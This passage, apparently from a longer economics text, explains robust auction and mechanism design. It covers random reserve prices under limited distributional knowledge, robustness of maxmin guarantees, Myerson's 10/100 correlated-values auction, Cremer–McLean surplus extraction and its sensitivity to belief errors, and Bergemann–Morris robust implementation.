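Suppose values lie between 0.5 and 1 and the threshold is 0.7. If only Ana's value is above the threshold, she pays 0.6. The seller cannot charge her 0.7, because she might then do better by claiming a lower value and taking an even chance of buying at 0.5. By drawing the threshold at random, a seller with two bidders can guarantee 74.63% of what a seller who knew their exact values would collect. Always charging 0.5 would guarantee only half. If values can vary tenfold instead of twofold, a random threshold guarantees 40.38%.

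### What one average is worth

Most sellers know more than the range of bidders' values but less than the full distribution. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, asked what a seller should do if she knows either the expected highest value, μ, or the expected second-highest value, η. The bidders draw their values independently from the same unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The seller could get either average from records of past sealed-bid second-price auctions without a reserve, where μ is the average top bid and η is the average price paid. The ambiguity set contains every distribution with the known average, and the seller wants the highest revenue guarantee over that set.

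A seller who knows only μ should run a second-price auction with a random reserve, and one who knows only η should run it with no reserve. Bachrach and colleagues proved, with matching upper and lower bounds, that no other mechanism has a higher guarantee in either case, including mechanisms that rely on the bidders' beliefs. Chung and Ely's theorem, covered in a later section, gives a similar result about dominant strategies when the doubt is about beliefs instead.

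The upper bound comes from one awkward distribution in the set. In the equal-revenue distribution with parameter a, a value is at least p with probability a/p, for p between a and 1, and exactly 1 with probability a. The virtual value at any x between a and 1 is x − (a/x)/(a/x²) = 0. On balance, then, the seller gains nothing by selling to anyone except a bidder with value 1, and even a seller who knew the distribution could earn no more than the probability that at least one of the n bidders has that value,

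1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Any second-price auction earns exactly this much, whatever its reserve between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agents are Ana and Ben, and μ is 1/2. The expected higher value of two draws from the equal-revenue distribution is a² − 2a·ln a, which equals 1/2 when a is about 0.111. No mechanism can then guarantee more than 1 − (1 − a)² ≈ 0.2095.

The lower bound comes from a particular random reserve. For two bidders, the probability that the reserve is at most x is

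H(x) = λ·( x·ln(x/a)/(x − a) − 1 ), for x between a and 1,

where λ is about 0.679, so that H(1) = 1. Half the time the reserve is below 0.38, and about 16% of the time it is above 0.75. If F is the true distribution of values, the seller's expected revenue is the integral, over x from 0 to 1, of

(1 − F(x)²)·(x·H(x))′ − 2·H(x)·F(x)·(1 − F(x)).

The first part is the value that sales create, and the second subtracts what the winner keeps when only one bidder's value is above x. Both depend on F only through F(x) at each x, so one can find the worst distribution by adding a penalty that holds the expected highest value at 1/2 and minimising at each x separately. Bachrach and colleagues chose H so that the minimum falls at exactly F(x) = 1 − a/x for every x above a, which is the equal-revenue distribution again. The random reserve earns 0.2095 against that distribution and more against any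 other with the same μ, so the two bounds are equal.

Four distributions that all have μ = 1/2 show what the seller is buying. The revenues below follow from the formulas above.

| True distribution of each value | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 | Random reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 with probability 0.29, otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
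| Equal-revenue, a = 0.111 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The random reserve is not strictly best in any row, and it is the worst of the three when values are uniform, but its revenue never falls below 0.2095. The plain auction can earn as little as 0.0858, which happens when values are all 0 or 1 and the winner often has no real competition. The fixed reserve can earn almost nothing when values cluster just below it.

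A seller who knows η can guarantee η with the plain auction, which always earns the second-highest value and so has expected revenue η under every distribution in the set. No mechanism can guarantee more, because the set also contains an equal-revenue distribution with 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ = η, against which nobody can earn more than η. Any reserve lowers the guarantee. If η is 0.21, for instance, a reserve of 0.25 earns nothing when both bidders' values are always 0.21.

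A seller who knows both averages and cares only about the guarantee should set no reserve when competition is strong enough. With two bidders and μ = 1/2, this means when η is above 0.2095. Values distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.75 have η = 0.25, so this seller would set no reserve, even though the best reserve for that distribution, 0.375, would raise revenue from 0.25 to 0.31.

Bachrach and colleagues also dropped the assumption of independence. If Ana's and Ben's values can be related in any way and the seller knows only μ = 1/2, the guarantee falls to about 0.187. In the worst case Ben's value is always zero, and the best random reserve has a density proportional to 1/x, the same shape as Bergemann and Schlag's random price. If the seller knows η, the plain auction is still best.

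A reserve price can become useful again when the seller has richer data. In Tang and Wang (2026), *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, the seller knows the whole distribution of one ranked value, such as the highest or second-highest, rather than just its average, and bidders' values may have different distributions. If the seller knows the distribution of the highest value, a posted price has the best guarantee. If the seller knows that of the second-highest, a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve has the best guarantee in regular cases and at least 58.6% of the best guarantee in all other cases.

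### Guarantees that fail just outside the set

A guarantee covers only the distributions that the seller thought to include, and revenue can fall to zero if the true distribution is slightly different. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) gives an example with one buyer, where the seller assumes only that the median of the buyer's value is 0.5. Posting a price of 0.5 guarantees revenue of 0.25, since the buyer accepts at least half the time. No mechanism guarantees more, because the value might be 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise. But if the median is actually 0.499, and the value is 0.499 half the time and 0 otherwise, the buyer never accepts and revenue is zero.

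Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if it still holds approximately at every distribution close to the ambiguity set. Two distributions are close if shifting probability a short way, say from a value of $10.23 to $10.24, turns one into the other. Many published maxmin mechanisms fail this test because the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on a few exact values and the mechanism is tailored to those values. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that in selling problems like this one, no positive guarantee obtained that way is robust. So the simplicity of a posted price is no evidence that it is robust, though authors in this field have often presented simple mechanisms as a benefit of designing for the worst case.

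Bachrach and colleagues' auctions pass the test. Their random reserve price puts no positive probability on any single number, so a small shift in values changes expected revenue only slightly. The plain auction's revenue is the second-highest value, which also changes only slightly. A continuously distributed random price from the regret literature passes for the same reason as the random reserve, but only if the lowest possible value is not too high.

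In Bergemann and Schlag's model, a seller who knows that the buyer's value is at least 0.5 minimises maximum regret by charging exactly 0.5 with probability 0.31 and otherwise drawing a price above 0.5 with density 1/p. The maximum regret is then 0.347. If the buyer's value is actually 0.499, which the seller had ruled out, the buyer never buys and the regret is 0.499.

The repair is to add to the ambiguity set every distribution within a chosen distance of it, and then solve the problem again. Ball and Kattwinkel measure distance by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. They prove that every mechanism's guarantee over a set enlarged this way is robust. In the example, the new rule spreads the lump of probability at 0.5 over slightly lower prices. If the seller allows for an average shift of 0.0053 or more, the prices reach down to 0.43, with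 density 2/p between 0.43 and 0.5. Regret for buyers with values above 0.5 rises from 0.347 to 0.358, while for a buyer with value 0.499 it falls to about 0.36.

The seller still has to choose the set and the distance, and that choice can determine which mechanism is maxmin. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that any mechanism that is optimal for some prior is also maxmin for some ambiguity set. For example, if a price of 0.7 is optimal for a prior, it is also maxmin over the set of all distributions that give the same probability as that prior to a buyer valuing the good at 0.7 or more. So a proof that a mechanism is maxmin is of little use to a seller who has no reason to choose the ambiguity set used in the proof.

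### Slightly wrong preferences

A seller can also be slightly wrong about what buyers want, as the gallery was about its collectors. Madarász and Prat, whose profit-based discounts corrected the gallery's menu, showed how large the discounts should be and how much the seller can still lose.

Scale profits so that the most the seller could make from any buyer is 1. Let ε be the largest distance between a real buyer and the buyer who stands for them in the model, and let K be the maximum rate at which willingness to pay changes with that distance. The model's estimate of what a buyer would pay for any item is then off by at most Kε. Let τ be the fraction of the profit on each item that the seller gives back. A collector who should have taken the painting will switch to a print only if the model's errors about the two items, which total at most 2Kε, outweigh the extra discount on the painting.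 The switch therefore costs the seller at most 2Kε/τ in profit, and the discount costs at most τ. The sum of these bounds is smallest when τ = √(2Kε), where it equals 2√(2Kε). Comparing the model's best menu with the truly best one uses the same argument again, so the total loss is at most 4√(2Kε).

This bound is very loose at realistic sizes. If the gallery's valuations may be off by 0.01 either way, the formula gives a 14% discount and a maximum loss of 0.57, which is more than the original revenue of 0.30. The errors would have to be below about 0.00003 to bring the bound down to a tenth of revenue. The 14% discount would actually earn about 0.26, and a seller who works through this particular menu can see that a 5% discount is enough. The print then costs 0.19, which a tourist who values it at 0.19 will pay. The painting costs 0.665, and a collector who values it at 0.99 and the print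 at 0.51 still prefers it. Revenue is 0.285.

The theorem shows that the loss shrinks to zero as the model improves, for any preferences that vary smoothly and any costs. According to Madarász and Prat's published version, no way of adjusting the model's prices has this property without profit-sharing.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) approaches the same problem without a discount rule. The seller knows how common each kind of buyer in the model is, but not exactly how real buyers of that kind differ from the model's description. Zhang and Zhou find conditions under which the best guarantee comes from a menu from which all versions of a given kind of buyer pick the same item. In the gallery, such a menu would price the print at 0.19 and the painting at 0.67, the most that the least enthusiastic collector would pay rather than switch to the print. It earns 0.286 whichever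 versions turn up, almost the same as the 5% discount.

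## Using agents' beliefs, and how accurately they must be known

When bidders' values are independent, Ana's beliefs about Ben don't depend on her own value, so the seller can learn nothing about her value from them. When values are correlated, bidders with different values also have different beliefs about their rivals. A seller who knows how these beliefs vary with value can offer bets that a bidder with one value finds fair and a bidder with another finds ruinous, and can earn more this way than by ignoring beliefs. But the seller has to know the beliefs quite precisely.

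### The 10/100 auction

Myerson's 1981 paper ends with an example in which values are not independent. Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, and the seller has no use for it. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A low bidder (one with value 10) therefore thinks the rival is also low with probability 2/3, while a high bidder thinks the rival is low with probability 1/3. Myerson's auction works as follows.

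| Reported values | Probability | What happens | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | 1/3 | One bidder, picked at random, buys at 100 | 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | 1/3 | The high bidder buys at 100 and the low bidder pays 30 for nothing | 130 |
| Both 10 | 1/3 | One bidder, picked at random, gets 15, and the other gets the object and 5 | −20 |

Average revenue is (100 + 130 − 20)/3 = 70. The object always goes to a bidder who values it most, and the higher value averages (100 + 100 + 10)/3 = 70, so the seller collects the full surplus.

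An honest low bidder gains 15 if the rival is low, either as cash or as 5 plus an object worth 10, and loses 30 if the rival is high. The average is (2/3)·15 − (1/3)·30 = 0, so a low bidder is just willing to take part. An honest high bidder pays 100 for an object worth 100 and also gains nothing. A high bidder who claims to be low loses 30 if the rival is high. If the rival is low, the liar gets either 15 in cash or an object worth 100 plus 5, which averages 60. The average gain from lying is (1/3)·60 − (2/3)·30 = 0, so a high bidder is just willing to be honest. A low bidder who claims to be high gains nothing and risks paying 100 for an object worth 10.

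Myerson conceded that this "may seem like a very strange auction" and explained it as two transactions. The seller sells the object at the highest reported value, and requires anyone who reports 10 to accept a side bet, in which the bidder pays 30 if the rival's value is 100 and collects 15 if it is 10. On average, a bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet, while one whose value is 100 loses 15. That loss cancels the high bidder's expected gain from reporting 10, which is a 1/3 chance of meeting a low rival, times a 1/2 chance of then getting the object, times a saving of 90.

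Without side bets, the seller earns most with a reserve price of 100. The object then sells for 100 whenever at least one bidder is high, which brings in 66.67 on average. No dominant-strategy auction earns more if bidders can never lose money by taking part. Selling to a pair of low bidders would bring in 10 in a third of cases, but the seller would have to charge a high bidder facing a low one 45 less in another third. Otherwise that high bidder could pretend to be low and win half the time at 10. Myerson also showed that no auction can earn more than 66.67 if the seller may never pay money to a bidder.

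### Full surplus extraction

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed exactly when a seller can extract the full surplus. For Bayesian mechanisms, the condition is convex independence, which means that no type's belief about the other agents is a weighted average of the beliefs of that agent's other types. With two types, this only requires their beliefs to differ, but with three types it requires more. Suppose an agent's three types think the rival is low with probability 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The middle belief is the average of the other two, so the middle type's expected loss from any bet is the average of the other types' expected losses. No bet can therefore be fair to the middle type and bad for both of the others.

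*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) sets out the proof in a form due to McAfee and Reny. The agents play some game, such as a second-price auction, that leaves type t with an average gain of v(t). The seller charges an entry fee that depends on what the other agents report. Under convex independence, there is a bet for each type t that costs t nothing on average and costs every other type something on average. The seller offers type t a fee of v(t) plus a large multiple of this bet. Type t then pays v(t) on average, which is the whole of its gain. If the multiple is large enough, any other type who chose this fee would pay more on average than the game is worth to them.

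In the 10/100 example, a second-price auction gives a high bidder an average profit of (1/3)·90 = 30 and a low bidder nothing. A bet that pays a bidder 1 if the rival is low and costs 2 if the rival is high breaks even on average for a low bidder and loses 1 on average for a high bidder. Multiplied by 30, the bet becomes an entry fee under which a bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. The seller can charge everyone this fee because it costs a high bidder 30 on average, which is what they would gain from the auction. The seller earns 40 on average from the auction and 30 from the fees, for a total of 70 again.

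Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy here, because a bidder's own report has no effect on their fee. Beliefs still matter because they determine whether a bidder thinks the fee is worth paying. So dominant strategies alone do not protect a seller against errors about beliefs. Bidders must also be willing to take part whatever they believe.

Economists have treated the theorem as a paradox because its condition is so easy to meet. If the rivals have at least as many possible types as the agent does, almost every set of beliefs satisfies it. Private information would then nearly always be worthless to the people who hold it, and sellers would nearly always run auctions full of lotteries, which they do not. Brooks and Du retell Myerson's story of encountering the problem in the late 1970s, when he spent 25 cents of a $100 computing budget at Northwestern University on each of three small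 auction problems. In the first two, values were correlated and the seller did as well as if there were no private information. In the third, values were independent and private information reduced the seller's revenue. Myerson built his theory on the third. Brooks and Du add that independence is hard to defend as realistic, since exactly independent values would be an extraordinary coincidence.

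The bets become unrealistically large as values approach independence. Suppose that each value is 10 or 100 with equal probability and that a bidder thinks the rival has the same value as their own with probability 51%. The seller can still extract the full surplus, but a bidder who values the object at 10 must accept a bet that pays them about 540 if the rival's value is 10 and costs them about 562 if it is 100. This raises average revenue to 77.05, from 74.5 with a reserve price of 100.

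Only risk-neutral bidders who can afford large losses would accept such terms. According to Lopomo and colleagues, earlier researchers found that extraction can fail because of risk aversion, limited liability, budget constraints, collusion or competition among sellers. If bidders' losses are limited, the seller may extract only part of the surplus. In the original 10/100 auction, if no bidder may lose more than 15, the seller can halve the bets and sell only half the time when both bidders report 10, which earns 68.33. Collusion is worse for the seller, since two bidders who agree to report 10 collect 20 and the object between them.

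*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), co-written by Alex Smolin, points to another difficulty. When a seller uses the same mechanism repeatedly, agents can learn from past allocations about the underlying state on which payments depend. A calibrated mechanism must remain incentive compatible given everything its repeated use reveals. With private values, the designer then does best to be fully transparent, and extraction based on correlation fails.

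### Bidders with the same beliefs and different values

Side bets separate high bidders from low ones only because they have different beliefs about the rival. Neeman (2004) pointed out in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* that full extraction depends on an unstated assumption that an agent's beliefs uniquely determine the agent's preferences.

Suppose that some bidders value the object at 100 but share the low bidders' view that the rival is low with probability 2/3, perhaps because they know their taste is unusual. If such a bidder reports 10 in Myerson's auction, they gain (2/3)·60 − (1/3)·30 = 30 on average. Larger bets would not help, because this bidder and a real low bidder evaluate every bet identically. If the seller sells to low bidders at all, a high bidder with the same beliefs must gain 90 for each unit of winning probability that the low bidder gets.

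The seller then faces the trade-off in Myerson's theory of independent values, but within the group that shares a belief. If a fraction g of that group has value 100, selling to its low-value members brings in 10(1 − g) per unit of winning probability and costs 90g in gains left to the high-value members, so it is worthwhile only if g is below 1/10.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, asked whether agents' beliefs usually determine their preferences. Cremer and McLean's condition is nearly always met among priors with a fixed finite number of types. But this family of priors is not convex, because a mixture of two priors with two types each can have four types. Heifetz and Neeman considered convex families instead. If such a family contains even one prior under which agents' beliefs do not determine their preferences,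 mixing a little of it into any other prior prevents full extraction. Full extraction is then impossible under almost every prior in the family.

According to Lopomo and colleagues, Barelli and later Chen and Xiong disputed this, arguing that the answer depends on what "almost every" means and that full extraction is the normal case under a topological definition. Chen and Xiong argue that a suitable mechanism that extracts all but a small amount under one prior also does so under every sufficiently close prior. The two sides are partly answering different questions. If only one in a hundred of the bidders who think the rival is probably low has a value of 100, the seller cannot extract everything but loses very little. The useful number for a seller is g, which cannot be learned from the dispute about what is generic.

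### Breaking the 10/100 auction

Now suppose that all low bidders have the same beliefs, all high bidders have the same beliefs, and the seller's estimate of these beliefs is slightly off.

Let l be the probability that a low bidder assigns to the rival being low. The bidder's expected gain from taking part is 15l − 30(1 − l) = 45l − 30, which is negative if l is below 2/3. A low bidder who puts the probability at 0.66 therefore stays out. If all low bidders stay out and the seller still sells to a lone high bidder at 100, revenue drops from 70 to 66.67, the same as with a reserve price.

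An error about high bidders' beliefs does far more damage. Let m be the probability that a high bidder assigns to the rival being low. Reporting 10 is worth 60m − 30(1 − m) = 90m − 30, so a high bidder with m = 0.34 instead of 1/3 will lie. If only one bidder has this belief, that bidder always reports 10, and revenue is 130 half the time and −20 the other half, averaging 55. If both have it, both always report 10, and the seller gives away the object and 20 in cash at every sale.

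The direction of the error matters too. Bidders who exaggerate how similar their rivals are to them, like those in the taste-projection model of Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, make the auction safer. Low bidders then think the bet is better than fair, and high bidders think it is worse than it is. Bidders who ignore the correlation and think each of a rival's values equally likely cause both problems, because a low bidder then expects to lose 7.5 by participating honestly and a high bidder expects to get 15 by lying.

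Myerson also noticed that the auction has a bad equilibrium even when all beliefs about values are correct. If each bidder expects the other to report 10 whatever their value, a low bidder gains 15 by reporting 10 and a high bidder gains 60, while a high bidder who honestly reports 100 gains nothing. The seller again loses 20 every time. Myerson noted that other optimal auctions for the example avoid this.

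### How large an error the seller can afford

The seller can allow for errors by making the bets larger and slightly more generous. Suppose l may be anywhere within e of 2/3 and m anywhere within e of 1/3, while the true frequencies are the ones the seller assumes. A bidder who reports 10 collects a if the rival also reports 10 and pays b if the rival reports 100. A high bidder still buys at 100, and one of two low bidders buys at 10. Myerson's auction has a = 15 and b = 30.

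The most pessimistic low bidder has l = 2/3 − e. This bidder takes part if (2/3 − e)·a ≥ (1/3 + e)·b, or b ≤ ka, where

k = (2 − 3e)/(1 + 3e).

The high bidder most tempted to lie has m = 1/3 + e. Lying brings a + 45 when the rival is low, since a liar wins half the time and saves 90, and costs b when the rival is high. Honesty therefore requires (2/3 − e)·b ≥ (1/3 + e)·(a + 45), or kb ≥ a + 45. The cheapest bets that satisfy both conditions have

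b = ka and a = 45/(k² − 1).

Under the true frequencies, the seller collects b in a third of cases and pays 2a in another third, so average revenue is

70 + (b − 2a)/3 = 70 − 15(2 − k)/(k² − 1).

| Allowed error e | Collected if the rival is low | Paid if the rival is high | Average revenue | Seller's loss if both report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.00 | 30.00 | 70.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 16.93 | 32.38 | 69.51 | 23.9 |
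| 0.02 | 19.15 | 35.05 | 68.92 | 28.3 |
| 0.03 | 21.73 | 38.08 | 68.21 | 33.5 |
| 0.04 | 24.76 | 41.56 | 67.35 | 39.5 |
| 0.05 | 28.34 | 45.59 | 66.30 | 46.7 |

Revenue falls to 66.67 when 2k² + 9k − 20 = 0, which gives k ≈ 1.631 and e ≈ 0.047. Beyond that point, the seller would earn more from a reserve of 100. Selling to low pairs only some of the time does not help. The bets can shrink in the same proportion, and as they do, the gain over 66.67 shrinks or changes sign.

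The last column shows the loss when e is too small. A seller who allows for an error of 0.03 gives up 1.79 on average to be protected against errors up to that size. If high bidders' beliefs fall outside that range and both bidders report 10, the loss per sale is 33.5 instead of 20.

The tolerance of 0.047 is specific to this example, in which using beliefs earns the seller only 3.33 more than a reserve price does. With values of 50 and 100 and the same probabilities, the surplus is 83.33, the best dominant-strategy auction in which no bidder can lose money earns 75, and the resized bets earn more than that until e reaches about 0.10. In the 51% example, where beliefs barely differ between the two types, the tolerance is only about 0.002.

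The tolerable error also depends on the form of the mechanism. The second-price auction with an entry fee of 60 or −30 also earns 70 when beliefs are exactly right. But if the seller adjusts the fee so that everyone still takes part, revenue falls below 66.67 at an error of only about 0.013. The fee has to be acceptable to high bidders who are too sure that their rival is also high, whereas high bidders in Myerson's mechanism face no bet.

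Much of the expense comes from insisting that every low bidder take part. A seller could keep the odds fair at exactly 2/3, make the bets large enough to keep high bidders honest, and let doubtful low bidders decline. If all of them declined, revenue would be 66.67. But those who accept think the rival is more likely to be low, and if they know something the seller does not, the seller loses money on the bets.

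### When beliefs are known only approximately

Lopomo and colleagues extended Cremer and McLean's theorem to a designer who knows only that each type's belief lies in some set. Full extraction is possible if no belief in one type's set is a weighted average of beliefs in the other types' sets. When exact beliefs satisfy the original condition, the sets around them satisfy this new one if the uncertainty is small enough, and violate it if the uncertainty is large enough. In the 10/100 example, the two sets do not overlap as long as e is below 1/6. At e = 1/6, a low bidder and a high bidder might both think the rival equally likely to be low or high.

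This allows far larger errors than 0.047 because Lopomo and colleagues define full extraction in a weaker sense. Each type must gain nothing under at least one belief in its set, but may gain under the others. By that definition, the resized bets achieve full extraction at e = 0.05, even though they earn 66.30 and a reserve earns more. A seller who reads that full extraction is still possible with small errors should therefore still calculate the revenue.

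If the sets of beliefs that two types might hold overlap, and the shared beliefs are varied enough, any menu of fees that works for all the shared beliefs must offer both types the same fee. If this holds for every pair of types, the menu contains a single fee. If, in addition, the seller's own belief is one that the type with the least to gain might hold, the best single fee is a fixed amount that this type will pay. Lopomo and colleagues conclude that when the seller knows beliefs only approximately, full extraction is neither the normal case nor a rare exception.

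The result is starker when values vary continuously. In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (2021), the same three economists consider agents whose beliefs change smoothly with their type, so types with nearly equal values have nearly equal beliefs. Any allowance for error in those beliefs, however small, then makes the sets of possible beliefs for neighbouring types overlap.

Suppose that Ana's value might be 0.60 or 0.61, and consider any belief about Ben that she might hold in both cases. By the argument behind revenue equivalence, her average gain under that belief must rise with her value at a rate equal to her average chance of winning. The same must be true for every other belief that the two types share. If those beliefs are varied enough, the equation can hold on average under all of them only if it holds separately for each value that Ben might have. The seller then cannot choose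 payments that are right only on average. If a higher report also never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, the mechanism must be ex post incentive compatible. A second-price auction meets this requirement, but a first-price auction does not, even if the error allowance is tiny.

The discontinuity concerns which mechanisms keep everyone exactly honest, but small departures from honesty sometimes do little harm. For example, a seller might ask bidders for their values and bid half of each reported value for them in a first-price auction. If Ana thinks that Ben's value is below y with probability y^1.1, while the seller assumed that this probability was y, she would report a value of 0.6 as 0.629, so the mechanism is not robust in this sense. But if both bidders had this belief, revenue would be only about 5% higher than the seller expected, and with an exponent of 0.9 it would be about 5%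 lower. In the 10/100 auction, a high bidder can lie only by a large amount. A small error in beliefs therefore does little harm if the agents' best response is a small lie, but can be disastrous if it is a large one.

Sometimes the seller has no ex post mechanism to fall back on. In 2012, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu applied this notion of small errors to settings where private information has several dimensions and affects other agents' values. According to Lopomo and colleagues, they found that implementation is then generically impossible.

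A principal may also know some features of agents' beliefs well and others not at all. Ollár and Penta, whom Lopomo and colleagues cite, study what a principal can implement when the only restrictions on beliefs are on moments, such as the average that an agent expects. The gallery can use one such average to sell prints, which it can make for everyone at no cost. Suppose Ana's and Ben's values for a print are each uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time they are equal, and otherwise they are independent. If Ana's value is v, she therefore expects Ben's to be 0.25 + 0.5v on average. The gallery charges Ana 2w − 0.5, where w is Ben's reported value, and she must decide whether to buy before learning w. She expects to pay 2(0.25 + 0.5v) − 0.5 = v, whatever v is, so she is just willing to buy. The gallery collects 0.5 from her on average, twice what the best fixed price would earn. Ben's report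 affects only Ana's price, so he gains nothing by lying.

The gallery needs to know only Ana's expectation, not the rest of her beliefs. If that expectation may be off by up to e, the gallery can lower the price by 2e and still earn 0.5 − 2e. This is more than the fixed price earns as long as e is below 0.125. With a single painting, one average would not be enough, because Ana's chance of winning depends on the whole distribution of Ben's values.

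Li and Wang (2024), in *A robust optimization approach to mechanism design*, study a designer who is confident that her estimate is within ε of the agents' beliefs and wants them to report their preferences honestly whatever their actual beliefs. They identify exactly when this requirement costs her no revenue. One simple case is a seller facing bidders with independent, uniform values, because a second-price auction with a reserve is already optimal and works under any beliefs. In the 10/100 example, the requirement always reduces revenue, but only by about 45e for small errors. Li and Wang also use the limit as ε shrinks to zero to give two justifications for the usual Bayesian approach, which treats beliefs as known exactly. The example supports that approach in that revenue approaches 70 as the error vanishes, but only if the seller builds in an allowance for the error. Myerson's original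 bets, which have no allowance, can fail however small the error is.

### Learning beliefs from data

If bidders' beliefs match actual frequencies, the seller can estimate them from past auctions. In the 10/100 case, estimating a probability of 2/3 to within 0.047, with a margin of two standard errors, takes records of the rivals faced by about 400 low bidders. With that precision, the seller only does as well as with a reserve price.

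Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, simulated a harder version of this problem. They focused on markets with few bidders, where the seller cannot take Bulow and Klemperer's advice and attract another. As an example, they cite a US government report on four agencies that in 2012 held 19,688 reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. More than a third had only one bidder.

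The simulation has one bidder, whose value is a whole number from 1 to 10, and an outside signal that also takes ten values and that the seller can verify. The two follow a rounded-off bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, which satisfies Cremer and McLean's condition. The seller sees a sample of past pairs of values and signals, estimates the distribution, and computes three mechanisms:

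- the best ex post mechanism, in which honesty and participation are worthwhile whatever the signal turns out to be
- the best Bayesian mechanism, which treats the estimate as exact
- the best robust mechanism, in which honesty and participation are worthwhile under every belief in a set that contains the true beliefs with probability of at least 95%

The bidder knows the true distribution and does whatever earns it the most, which may mean lying or not taking part. Albert and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times.

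Even with 10,000 observations, the Bayesian mechanism earned no more than the ex post one, and its results varied so much that the confidence interval did not fit on the graph. The robust mechanism earned about the same as the ex post mechanism when data were scarce, and significantly more once there were about 10,000 observations. With 10,000 observations spread over ten values, the seller has about 1,000 for each and can estimate a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.01, which is still too imprecise for the Bayesian mechanism.

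The robust mechanism needed less data when the correlation was stronger or when the ten signals were merged into two groups, which leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. With plentiful data, however, using all ten signals earned more. The choice of 95% made little difference.

Albert and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound, because the simulated seller starts with no knowledge of the distribution and uses a crude method to estimate it. But the simulation favours the seller by assuming that the bidder's beliefs are the true conditional probabilities, which enough data on values and signals will eventually reveal. If bidders' beliefs are wrong, a larger sample gives the seller a more accurate estimate of the true probabilities but does not reveal what bidders believe.

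## Mechanisms that work whatever agents believe

A principal who cannot learn what agents believe can instead look for a mechanism that works whatever they believe about one another's values and about one another's beliefs. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed much of the theory of such mechanisms.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In an earlier example, Ana's value is 0.8 and a friend has told her that Ben's is 0.4. Ben doesn't know she was told, so he bids 0.20 in a first-price auction. If bids are in whole hundredths, Ana wins with 0.21. Now suppose someone warns Ben that Ana knows his value, and Ana doesn't hear about the warning. Ben expects her to bid 0.21, so he bids 0.22 and wins, although he values the painting half as much as she does. The warning changed Ben's belief about Ana's beliefs, but neither bidder's belief about the other's value. In a second-price auction,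 Ana would have bought the painting for 0.40 with or without the warning.

An agent's first-order beliefs are about the others' payoff types, second-order beliefs are about the others' first-order beliefs, and so on without end. This sequence is the agent's belief hierarchy. Harsanyi's types let us describe a hierarchy without writing it all out. *Robust Implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2003) defines a type space as a list of each agent's possible types, where each type has a payoff type and a probability distribution over the other agents' types. In the example, Ben has an unwarned type and a warned type, both with value 0.4. The unwarned type is sure that Ana is uninformed, and the warned type is sure that she is informed. The informed Ana is sure that Ben is unwarned. The higher-order beliefs follow from these. For instance, the warned Ben believes that Ana believes that he thinks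 she is uninformed.

In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) credit Harsanyi with the insight that assuming less common knowledge is equivalent to using a larger type space. The standard auction model uses a very small type space, with a single type for each value, and enlarging it can change the results. In a model by Fang and Morris that the essay describes, each bidder also receives a noisy signal of the rival's value, and first-price and second-price auctions then cannot be ranked by revenue in general.

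The largest type space is the universal type space, which Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed in 1985. It combines every coherent belief hierarchy with every payoff type, so for any beliefs a bidder with value 10 might hold, it includes a bidder with value 100 who holds the same beliefs. Neeman's argument against full surplus extraction relied on bidders who have the same beliefs but different values.

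### When the ex post condition is necessary

A mechanism implements a rule if it has an equilibrium that produces an outcome the rule allows at every profile of payoff types. Ex post incentive compatibility is enough to implement a rule on every type space, because it makes truthful reporting an equilibrium whatever the agents believe.

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked whether a weaker requirement would be enough. They made the principal's task as easy as possible by letting her know the type space and tailor the mechanism to it. For each type space she might face, she only needs some mechanism that succeeds on it.

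Suppose the designer wants one particular outcome f(v, w), payments included, when Ana's payoff type is v and Ben's is w. One possible type space contains, for every v and w, a version of Ana who has payoff type v and is sure that Ben's is w. This version expects f(v, w) if she is honest. If she imitates the version with payoff type r and the same belief about Ben, she expects f(r, w), because the outcome depends only on payoff types. Honesty must be at least as good for her, which is exactly the ex post condition at (v, w). The same argument works for every pair of payoff types and for Ben.

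The theorem also covers a principal who would accept more than one outcome, provided the environment is separable. There, an outcome has a common part, which may affect everyone, and a private part for each agent, which affects only that agent. The principal must want exactly one common part at each profile of payoff types. She may accept several private parts for each agent, but which ones she accepts for one agent cannot depend on what another receives. For example, an auctioneer who cares only about who wins and can set any payments meets these conditions.

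Tailoring the payments to beliefs, as Myerson's side bets do, would not let that auctioneer implement any new rule. For each w, consider the versions of Ana who are sure that Ben is one particular type with payoff type w. What each of them pays when she is right gives a set of payments that satisfies the ex post condition for Ana. The same exercise for Ben gives payments that satisfy it for him, and together they form an ex post mechanism with the same winners. Morris and Bergemann (2004), in a working-paper version of *Robust Mechanism Design*, explain that the principal can use side bets to extract agents' beliefs in full, so the only remaining difficulty is to separate types with the same beliefs and different payoff types, and rich type spaces contain many of these.

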